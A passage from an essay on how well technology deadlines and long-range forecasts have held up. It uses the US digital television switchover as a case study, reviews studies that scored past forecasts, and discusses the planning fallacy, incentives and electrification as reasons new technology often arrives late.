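- fewer than 85% of households with television could receive digital broadcasts.

The Clinton administration had wanted a firm date. Larry Irving, its chief adviser on telecommunications, told a Senate committee that the administration regretted the decision (*Testimony of Assistant Secretary Irving on the Views of the Administration*, 1997). He warned that stations could now time their conversion to keep their analogue channels indefinitely.

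The exceptions make it harder to say whether the country missed the legal deadline at all. Goldstein (2005), in *Digital Broadcast Television Transition*, testimony for the same auditors, described the deadline as December 2006 or the 85% mark, "whichever is later". A station still broadcasting in analogue in 2007 was therefore within the law if fewer than 85% of the homes in its market were ready. People who remember the deadline as simply 2006 are thinking of the FCC's target.

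In 2002 GAO found that the FCC had not decided how to count the 85%. It had not settled what counted as a market, how to measure readiness, or whether to include cable subscribers who lacked the equipment to watch digital channels. More than four-fifths of households got their main television service from cable or satellite. If all of them counted, the country was already close to 85%, but if only homes with digital equipment counted, it was far below.

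### How fast viewers switched

By 1999 the Congressional Budget Office thought the country was unlikely to reach 85% by 2006, according to RCR Wireless' *CBO forecasts digital TV will be delayed*. The office doubted that there would be enough digital programmes or enough ways to receive them. It also thought broadcasters had little reason to hurry, since they could keep using both channels for as long as that was profitable. The delay would probably reduce the $6.1 billion that the office expected from the sale of the analogue channels.

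Others reached similar conclusions from sales figures and from history. James Gattuso of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, calculated that under the manufacturers' own early sales projection, only 30% of homes would have digital television by 2006 (*James Gattuso Digital Television Testimony*). At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2001 or 2002, a speaker compared the deadline with the adoption of colour television, which had taken about 20 years.

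The adoption figures look inconsistent at first, because they measure different things.

| Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Television equipment sold that could receive digital broadcasts | About 1% |
| Early 2005 | Homes with a set that could decode digital broadcasts | Under 3% |
| End of 2007 | Homes that owned a digital television | About 50% |
| January 2008 | Homes that could keep watching after the switch-off | About 90% |
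| June 2009 | Homes that could keep watching after the switch-off | About 97% |

Americans bought about 28 million television sets in 2001, of which about 1.5 million were digital. Most of the digital sets were only monitors, without the tuner needed to receive a digital broadcast, so GAO put the share of equipment that could receive one at about 1%. The average digital set cost more than $1,800. Homes already contained roughly 250 million sets, nearly all of them analogue, and a set lasted about ten years. Even if every set sold from 2002 to 2006 had been digital, they would have replaced only a little over half of the old ones.

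In a survey of 1,000 households for GAO, 40% had never heard of the transition to digital television, and 68% did not know that most existing sets would need a converter to keep receiving broadcasts. GAO staff also posed as customers in 23 shops. In 18 of them, the sales staff got at least one important fact wrong, and four said that nobody could receive digital television through an aerial.

Michael Powell, then the FCC's chairman, saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Networks had little reason to make digital programmes, and cable companies had little reason to carry them, until more people owned digital sets. But people had little reason to buy the sets until there was more to watch.

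In early 2005, under 3% of homes had a set that could decode a digital broadcast. Hart adds that perhaps more than 80% already received digital signals by cable or satellite, but this seems too high. In an early 2004 survey that Goldstein used, 57% of households watched through cable and 19% through satellite. That makes 76% altogether, and cable companies still sent their customers an average of 73 analogue channels. Hart's figure is closer to the share of homes with any subscription, analogue or digital.

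According to the survey, only about 19% of households, or 21 million, relied entirely on analogue broadcasts received through an aerial. Of these, 48% had incomes below $30,000 a year, compared with about 29% of cable and satellite subscribers, so Congress had to worry about the cost of even a cheap converter box.

The Congressional Research Service, using industry figures, reported that about half of homes owned a digital television by the end of 2007. Some of the increase since 2005 probably comes from counting sets without tuners. But prices had also fallen, to a projected average of $819, and the FCC had required digital tuners in new sets, starting with the largest in 2004 and finishing with the small ones in 2007.

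The audience-research company Nielsen reported only weeks later that about 90% of households were ready. It counted a home as ready unless the home relied mainly on an aerial and an analogue set, so nearly all cable and satellite subscribers qualified, whatever television they owned. Whether the country had reached 85% by then still depended on which homes were counted as ready.

### The moves to February and June 2009

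In 2004 Kenneth Ferree, who ran the part of the FCC responsible for television, proposed a way to end the transition. Analogue broadcasts would continue until the end of 2008, and the FCC would count cable and satellite subscribers towards the 85% even if they watched on analogue sets. Broadcasters strongly opposed this. They said that 73 million sets would need converters at about $300 each, or about $22 billion in total. Motorola, which wanted the old channels for new wireless services, thought manufacturers could make the converters for $50 to $75.

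The U.S. Congress' *Digital Television Transition and Public Safety Act of 2005* dropped the 85% test and moved the deadline from 31 December 2006 to 17 February 2009. The new deadline applied only to full-power stations, so some small local stations could continue in analogue. Joe Barton, who chaired the responsible House committee, wanted to keep the 2006 date, but few of his colleagues thought that was realistic. Congress chose mid-February so that the switch would come after the Super Bowl.

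The act was part of a larger law for reducing the deficit, but by this time an early date no longer helped the budget. Companies would pay less for channels that they could not use for years, and the U.S. Congress' *Auction Reform Act of 2002* (2002) had already removed the deadlines for selling them. The Congressional Budget Office later told Senate staff that, purely for the budget, a later switch would be better, according to Next TV's *CBO Concerned About 2006 DTV Deadline*. The FCC's main auction in early 2008 raised about $20 billion, more than three times the office's 1999 projection, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same channels.

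Congress also agreed to help people pay for converter boxes. From January 2008 each household could ask for two coupons worth up to $40 each. Democrats had wanted at least $3 billion for the coupons, but the parties compromised on $890 million, with an option to increase it. By the end of the year people had requested 40 million coupons but used only 16 million. The programme ran out of money on 5 January 2009, six weeks before the switch-off, with almost 7% of households still unprepared.

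Barack Obama's transition team asked Congress for a delay three days later. The Senate agreed unanimously. The delay failed in the House on 28 January because the fast procedure required a two-thirds majority, but the House approved a second version on 4 February. Obama signed it on 11 February, six days before the old deadline. Stations could still switch early if they told the FCC in advance, and about half of the 1,787 full-power stations had switched before the new deadline of 12 June.

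The day itself went fairly smoothly. The FCC took 317,000 calls, mostly about how to work the converter boxes, and callers waited about five minutes on average. Only about 2.5% of households were still unprepared.

Hart says the extra four months made the switch easier, because the unprepared share had been over 5% in February. Nielsen's figures support a smaller effect. The share was already down to 4.4% by 15 February, two days before the old deadline. It had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the previous eight weeks, and it fell by only 1.9 in the next sixteen. People may have acted more slowly once the deadline had moved. Those still unprepared may also have been the hardest to reach, in which case they needed the extra time most.

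### Late for one plan, early for the other

The switch-off came almost two and a half years after the date the FCC set in 1997. The FCC had expected it within nine years and nine months of the decision, but it took a little over twelve years, about a quarter longer than planned.

The 1992 plan allowed 15 years for the switch to digital television. Counted from the adoption of the channel table in April 1997, that period would have ended in April 2012. Stations finished about 34 months before then, and about 29 months after the more recent target. The 15-year estimate was too cautious, but it was closer than many people assume when they cite digital television as a case of extreme delay.

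That comparison makes the 1992 plan look slightly more accurate than it was, because it ignores the time before the 15 years began. If the tests in 1993 had produced a winner and the FCC had issued its channel table that year, the 15 years would have ended in 2008, about a year before the actual switch-off in June 2009. Anyone in 1992 predicting the switch-off year had to guess both how long the standard would take and how long viewers would take to buy new sets, and the FCC had tried to estimate only the second.

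Unlike the older plan, the 1997 target set a fixed year, so it could be missed. It also depended more on households, which had made no commitment to it. Engineers had a working digital system by late 1995, when the FCC's advisers recommended it, and most of the later delay came because people and stations took time to adopt it. Congress could have ended analogue broadcasts on the last day of 2006, but that would have left millions of televisions without a picture.

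### Countries that switched earlier and later

Berlin switched to digital television in 2003, and members of the US Congress held a hearing the next year on what they could learn from it. GAO credited the switch's success to extensive publicity, help for poorer households to buy converter boxes, and a date that was close and widely known.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands ended analogue broadcasts in 2006, the year the US had originally chosen. Most homes in both countries already had cable, so few viewers needed new equipment, and the change was much easier than it would be where most people used aerials.

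The Japanese government based its date on how long a television lasted in Japan, which it took to be about eight years, and on how far it expected mass production to reduce the price of digital sets. It concluded that it could switch off analogue broadcasts in 2011 without much harm to anyone. Japan met that date in July 2011, except in three prefectures damaged by that year's earthquake, which switched the following March. The Americans could have made a similar calculation, and Quello's remark that people would keep their sets longer than seven years was a rough version of it.

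In Britain, ministers suggested in 1999 that the switch might take place between 2006 and 2010. They said it would go ahead only when at least 95% of households could receive digital signals, and that they would also consider whether people could afford the equipment. In 2005 they announced a new region-by-region timetable running from 2008 to 2012. The last region, Northern Ireland, switched in October 2012, so Britain met its revised timetable but missed the first by about two years, a delay similar to the American one.

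Canada at first set no strict deadline, and its government said consumers could upgrade at their own pace. The regulator later chose 31 August 2011, and stations in the larger markets switched to digital that day.

The European Commission's *Accelerating the transition from analogue to digital broadcasting* (2005) reported that one group of EU countries planned to finish switching to digital by 2010 and another by 2012, while some had announced no date. The Commission proposed that all member states finish by the beginning of 2012. Most had finished by the end of that year, though a few took longer.

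In 2006, countries in Europe, Africa and parts of Asia also agreed on a date through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of the airwaves. After 17 June 2015, they would no longer have to protect most of one another's analogue broadcasts from interference. The Radio Spectrum Policy Group, which advises the European Commission, called this date the legal deadline and 2012 the EU's objective. The agreement did not force a country to switch off its analogue broadcasts, but a country that continued them risked interference from its neighbours' new services.

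In 2008 the South African government adopted a policy to end analogue broadcasts in November 2011, after three years of broadcasting in both analogue and digital. It missed that date and the international deadline of June 2015. A long legal dispute over the design of the converter boxes delayed their supply to poor households. In 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down a later deadline two days before it was to take effect, because the minister had not consulted properly. Another court blocked the next deadline in March 2025, and in late 2026 the country still had no switch-off date. Nigeria also missed the June 2015 deadline and now aims to finish in December 2028, more than thirteen years late.

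South Africa and Nigeria were adopting a technology that other countries had already proved, using existing standards and equipment that had become far cheaper since 2001. Their delays were still much longer than the American one, partly because more of their people rely on aerials and fewer can afford a converter. The rest of the delay came from court cases and shortages of public money, which no engineer could have predicted from the state of the technology.

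### The next American switch

US broadcasters now want to move to a newer digital standard, ATSC 3.0, which most existing sets cannot receive without extra equipment. Since 2017 the FCC has allowed stations to use it but has not required them to. In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to set deadlines for completing the change, February 2028 for stations in the 55 largest markets and February 2030 for the rest. In October 2025 the FCC instead proposed letting each station decide when to stop using the older standard, with no national date.

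## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

Critics of technology forecasting like to quote failed predictions, such as Steve Ballmer's claim, when he ran Microsoft, that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Defenders quote successes, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 uncrewed ships, but no people, would have landed on Mars. These examples don't show how often forecasts come true, because people pick them for how they turned out. If 900 of a thousand predictions came true, the other hundred would still be enough to fill a book of famous mistakes. Similarly, the software engineer Dan Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can still advertise 20 successes.

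Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that most arguments he had seen on either side relied on examples like these. A better test scores every forecast in a set chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. Few people have done this. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises went back to check them. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which researchers named ten research communities they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score the list once they had data through 2021. The paper reports that a search for those scores found none.

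### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked a panel of eight experts to grade each forecast. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 one that had not come true yet, 4 a wrong one and 5 an absurd one. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was 2 or better.

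The panel gave its best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. It gave its worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields. Albright asked whether Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, had made computing easier to predict, and this may partly explain the difference. But businesses already used computers in 1967, and engineers had already built lasers and communications satellites, so some of the most successful forecasts were about how far an existing technology would spread. Predicting when someone will first build a machine that nobody yet knows how to build is a different task.

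Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thought it hard to tell whether 45% was a good result. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so there is nothing to compare the figure with. Many of the forecasts were also vague, and the panel disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit, which can be read in many ways.

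Muehlhauser was more confident that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. That might mean only that they thought most of the items likely, but they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which puts the probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was likelier than these, each had a probability above 83%, and more than 83 of the 100 should have come true. Kahn and Wiener did considerably worse than untrained people in psychological studies, who are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question.

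Albright's scale gives little information about how late innovations were. In 2002, an innovation that would arrive in 2005 and one that would never arrive both deserved a "not yet", and one that had arrived decades early counted as a success.

### Forecasts with a date attached

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored the timing of about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003.

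Equivalently, a forecast succeeds under this rule if its stretch factor is between 0.7 and 1.3. The stretch factor is the time an event took divided by the time predicted, both counted from the day of the prediction. The FCC's 1997 target for ending analogue television has a stretch factor of about 1.25, so it would succeed, though it would narrowly fail if the scorers counted in whole calendar years.

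Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this test, 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the test allowed them larger errors, with six years allowed on a twenty-year forecast and only a year and a half on a five-year one.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a larger study of long-range forecasts from the company behind that work. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team was able to check 435 of them, of which 128 were about technology and the rest about population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. About 35% of the 435 succeeded under the same 30% rule.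 Among the technology forecasts, 37% did.

This time, accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years, and 36% for more than 20. For long-range technology forecasts, one study reported a success rate of 14% and the other 37%, though both used the same rule. The most likely reason is that they drew on different documents, in which case neither figure would be a reliable guide to the next set of forecasts.

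Mullins found larger differences between methods. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend with numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Extrapolating a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table partly compares easy subjects with hard ones. Half of the 80 forecasts in the top row came from the United Nations and covered urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Nearly all of the 61 in the bottom row came from a single exercise, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran for RAND in 1964. This limits how much the bottom row counts against the surveys that put human-level AI near 2050, which also asked experts.

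Mullins also compared the methods with random guessing. She imagined an event that was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, and a guesser who picked a forecast length between 1 and 36 years at random. Under the 30% rule, the guesser's target is about twelve years wide on average, so the guess succeeds about 21% of the time. She concluded that every method beat guessing, but her test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, not whether any was better, and the experts' success rate was below 21%. Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing, or the similar one that Fye and colleagues used.

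Many of the old forecasts were so loosely worded that checking them involved guesswork. One from 1964 was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka, in use since 1942, already fit that description. Another was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

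### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's study is the most favourable of the systematic studies. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that predicted the military technology of 2020, and took 81 forecasts from five sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. The forecasts included laser-guided tank ammunition, robot scouts, and swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets.

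Ten senior scientists who worked for the US Army judged the forecasts, each grading only those in fields they knew. A technology counted as available if someone anywhere in the world had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale, or begun using one, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing grade, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

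Kott and Perconti called the overall accuracy "quite high". Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) puts it at 76%. This is far above the other studies' results, but the test was much easier to pass. Under the 30% rule, a twenty-year forecast of a weapon that appeared ten years early would count as a failure, but Kott and Perconti counted it as a complete success. They also left out statements too vague to judge.

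They tested whether the technologies were feasible and deliberately ignored how widely they were used, because armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon in quantity. Their result suggests that people who know a field well can often predict what engineers will be able to build in 20 to 30 years, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict when those technologies will be widely used.

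### Karnofsky's and Luu's verdicts

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. Some readers replied that nobody can foresee anything useful so far ahead. To test this, he paid the company Arb Research to score the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

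Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
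| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Arb had also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Among the most difficult predictions, excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' combined record was mediocre at worst and certainly not hopeless. He added that they had made their predictions casually, while people forecasting advanced AI had spent thousands of hours on the question.

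Luu's assessment was much harsher. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most had made predictions too vague or too far ahead to score. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

Both men tried to choose their forecasters without first checking their accuracy, but they chose very different people. Futurists usually become well known by making striking predictions, which are less likely to come true, while novelists can become famous without making any. Luu also scored a few people he remembered as having good records, which he admitted was a biased way to choose them. Steve Yegge, a software engineer with inside knowledge of Amazon and Google, was right half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, so his score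 partly reflects his choice of easy questions.

Luu was also a stricter grader. He counted near misses as misses and refused to score a statement that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong. He objected that Arb had marked as right a passage made up mostly of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Yet he accepted that the science-fiction writers did significantly better than his futurists even if near misses counted as wrong. That change lowers the writers' scores only to between 28% and 40% (last column of the table), still well above 10%. Most of the gap must come from the choice of people and from decisions about which statements were predictions. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because nobody has scored both groups by the same rules.

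Some of Arb's grades were arguably too harsh. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb had marked the prediction as wrong.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer describes a small test that gives some idea of how much a prediction's grade depends on the grader. He had a language model find and grade Asimov's predictions in one newspaper article, using Arb's scale. The model's grades matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and were generally harsher. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so the disagreement might otherwise have been larger.

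### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil, an inventor and author, is the clearest example of how much scores for the same forecaster can differ. He has said that 86% of his predictions came true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, repeating the claim, wrote that 115 of 147 predictions had been correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score would be 78%. As evidence, Diamandis linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the version of that list from the time of Diamandis's article and got 7%.

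Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers on LessWrong to grade predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. The predictions for 2019 did much worse, with only 12% true. According to Karnofsky, 52% were false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

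Luu objected that these percentages were shares of all the volunteers' grades, not of the predictions. Many volunteers had skipped some predictions, so the predictions that more people graded counted for more. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, excluded the nine volunteers who had skipped the most predictions and recounted. The number of true predictions, out of 105, depended on how each prediction's grades were combined.

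| Test for counting a prediction as true | Number true | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median grade of 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Average grade below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common grade of 1 | 14 | 13% |

All four results come from the same grades. For a prediction about cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, the most common grade was "true", but the average was about 2.5 because many volunteers thought the prediction was wrong. The volunteers probably disagreed about what Kurzweil meant by "very effective" and "widely used".

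None of these methods gives a result close to 86%. Even in Karnofsky's more generous comparison, which counts weakly true predictions, perhaps a quarter of those for 2019 came true. Kurzweil's own count covers a different set of 147 predictions, which may have been easier, and he graded them himself.

Luu found that Kurzweil tended to expect things too soon and that he has pushed some of his dates back. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could in effect live indefinitely. By 2016 he was predicting this for 2029, which was three years further off than it had been in 2001.

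In 2001 Kurzweil based the prediction on his claim that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year. The actual figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the increase was slowing. Luu concluded that Kurzweil had rounded up the evidence to fit his belief in ever faster progress.

### Extrapolating measured trends

Trends are a better guide when forecasters measure them carefully and predict only the next values in the series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, they fitted a formula using only the data available by then and compared its predictions with the costs that followed.

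Two of the formulas they tested are well known. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

Here *t* is time in years, *m* is the rate of decline and *B* is a constant. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is the total number of units ever made, and *w* measures how quickly cost falls as that total grows. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

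The two laws give nearly the same answer because the total number of units usually grows by a steady percentage too. Suppose the total quadruples every five years while the cost halves. The data would fit equally well with cost halving every five years or halving whenever the total quadruples. In general, *w* equals *m* divided by the growth rate of the total. The laws would give different answers only if production slowed sharply, because cost would then fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

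Costs have also followed Wright's law in newer industries. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen by an average of 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload ever launched. At that rate, the cost falls by about 21% each time the total doubles.

Even these forecasts are much less certain for more distant years. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, or a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of more than a factor of five, or a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

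Experts were far too pessimistic about the cost of solar power. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that researchers use to study climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it cost about $20 at the actual rate. Anyone who used these projections to predict when solar power would become cheap would have picked a date much too late.

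The success of cost curves has limits. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, so their sample excluded technologies that never reached the market. A cost curve also predicts only future costs. Luu notes that Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but Dixon concluded that homes would have many of them, and people bought mobile phones instead. Similarly, the record of cost curves supports the trend in the price of computation that Cotra used, but not her judgement of how much computation transformative AI would need.

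### Whether forecasts tend to be too early

Many people believe that technology usually arrives later than forecasters expect, and Muehlhauser once thought something similar. His earlier post *Futurism's Track Record* gave impressions based on wide reading, not on a count of forecasts. He thought futurists had been good at saying what was possible but often too optimistic about when it would happen, and that educated opinion in general had almost always underestimated what technology would eventually do.

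Two studies counted how often forecasts overestimated or underestimated the time an event would take. Fye and colleagues found the two errors equally likely, and Mullins reached the same conclusion for longer-range forecasts. Across all the forecasting methods she studied, the events that happened occurred an average of about one year earlier than predicted.

But nobody can calculate a timing error for an event that has not happened. Suppose forecasters predict that ten inventions will arrive in 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005, and four still do not exist in 2018. The errors for the six that arrived cancel out, so the forecasts look unbiased, although seven of the ten inventions had not arrived by 2000.

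This effect could be large in Mullins's study, because only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her final sample had come true at any date. Some of the other 187 were wrong about a population or a growth rate, so they can't be described as early or late. But any that predicted a new technology gave too early a date, even if the technology does eventually arrive.

The contrast is greatest for the forecasts that came from asking experts. Only 19 of the 58 in the final sample had come true, and those events happened an average of about six years earlier than predicted. The experts of 1964 predicted some developments too late, and many others they expected still had not happened half a century later. Adding a fixed delay to all their dates would have made the dates that were already too late even less accurate.

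Mullins also excluded twelve forecasts whose timing was wrong by more than 23 years. Nine of those events happened earlier than predicted. Five of those nine had happened before the forecast was made, so the forecasters probably meant something else.

The evidence is thinnest for forecasts of 30 years or more. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years because there were so few. The forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed looked 20 to 29 years ahead. Arb scored several hundred predictions it classed as 30 years or longer, but most had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The undated predictions therefore can't be used to tell whether the writers were early or late.

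Besides Albright's hundred forecasts, Kott and Perconti cite only one set made this far ahead, 18 statements from 1981 about mental health care in 2011. Thirteen proved right, and tossing a coin for each statement would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

Three documents in Mullins's sample dated from 1970 or earlier, early enough for a forecast about 2000 to cover at least 30 years. They supplied 133 of the forecasts she checked. Of these, 40 were about population, some of the others were for the 1970s and 1980s, and 32 came from the Kahn and Wiener book that Albright had also scored. The longest forecast in Mullins's final sample covered 36 years, while the AI researchers in the 2016 survey gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years.

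## Why new technology often takes longer than expected

Researchers and engineers have offered several explanations for why technology arrives later than predicted. Predictions can be too early because people are overconfident about their own plans or are rewarded for announcing an early date. The technology itself can also be slow because it depends on other changes, its users wait for one another to adopt it, or it fails in rare situations.

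### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that your own project will go to plan, even when you know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979. They suggested that people predict how long a task will take by imagining doing it step by step, and ignore how long similar tasks took.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for three predictions of when they would hand in the thesis.

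| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 4 of 37 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 11 of 37 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 18 of 37 |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate. This average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the worst case.

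In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting. People talked mostly about their plans and little about past experience. When asked about earlier delays, they blamed unusual outside events. An academic who never finishes her weekend work might blame a visit from her in-laws, then expect to finish this weekend because they are away. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction, which is good evidence that ignoring the past caused it. According to *Backward planning*, other researchers have since found the same bias in many personal, academic and work tasks.

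The students' predictions were still informative. Those who expected to take longer tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew how late students usually were could have corrected the predictions.

The planning fallacy also seems to apply only to people's own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long someone else would take, the observers overestimated the time. The fallacy therefore better explains why engineers finish their own machines late than why outsiders expect those machines too soon.

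A thesis is also very different from a major new technology. Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House, which was expected to take about six years and took sixteen, and Canada's transcontinental railway, which was expected to take ten and took fourteen. But these cases are famous because they were late, and an economic depression and political changes caused some of the railway's delay.

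### Incentives

Unlike the students, who had nothing obvious to gain from an early date, people who announce dates in public often benefit from early ones. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public projects may deliberately underestimate time and cost to win political approval. A company that announces an exciting date can attract investors and customers now, and will have to explain any delay only later.

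*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives several examples. Many people paid Tesla for self-driving software because they expected to use their own cars as driverless taxis. In 2024 the company announced that its taxi service would use specially built vehicles instead. In October 2025 its chief executive said the service in Austin, which had started with 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double the fleet. The head of one robot company has said humanoid robots will be in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would be far faster than mobile phones or the internet spread.

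These examples show that people have announced early dates they stood to gain from, but they don't show that the gain was the reason. Someone who sincerely believed in the technology might have given the same dates. Similarly, the 2006 target for digital television suited the federal budget, but that may not be why it was chosen.

Incentives can also favour caution. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one founder after another at a humanoid-robot conference tried to lower expectations, perhaps because customers were starting to ask for robots that did useful work. Brooks, who is scornful of humanoids, has a company that makes warehouse robots on wheels.

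### Complementary change

A technology can work well and still be of little use until people change other things around it. The standard example is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. According to History News Network, factories had many floors so that everything could be close to the engine. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

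*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Electricity probably first drove machinery in a factory in 1883, and a reliable motor of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old kind of shafts and belts. Replacing only the engine saved some fuel but left factories working much as before.

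Engineers then gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually put a motor on every machine. This let managers arrange the machines to suit the work rather than along a shaft.

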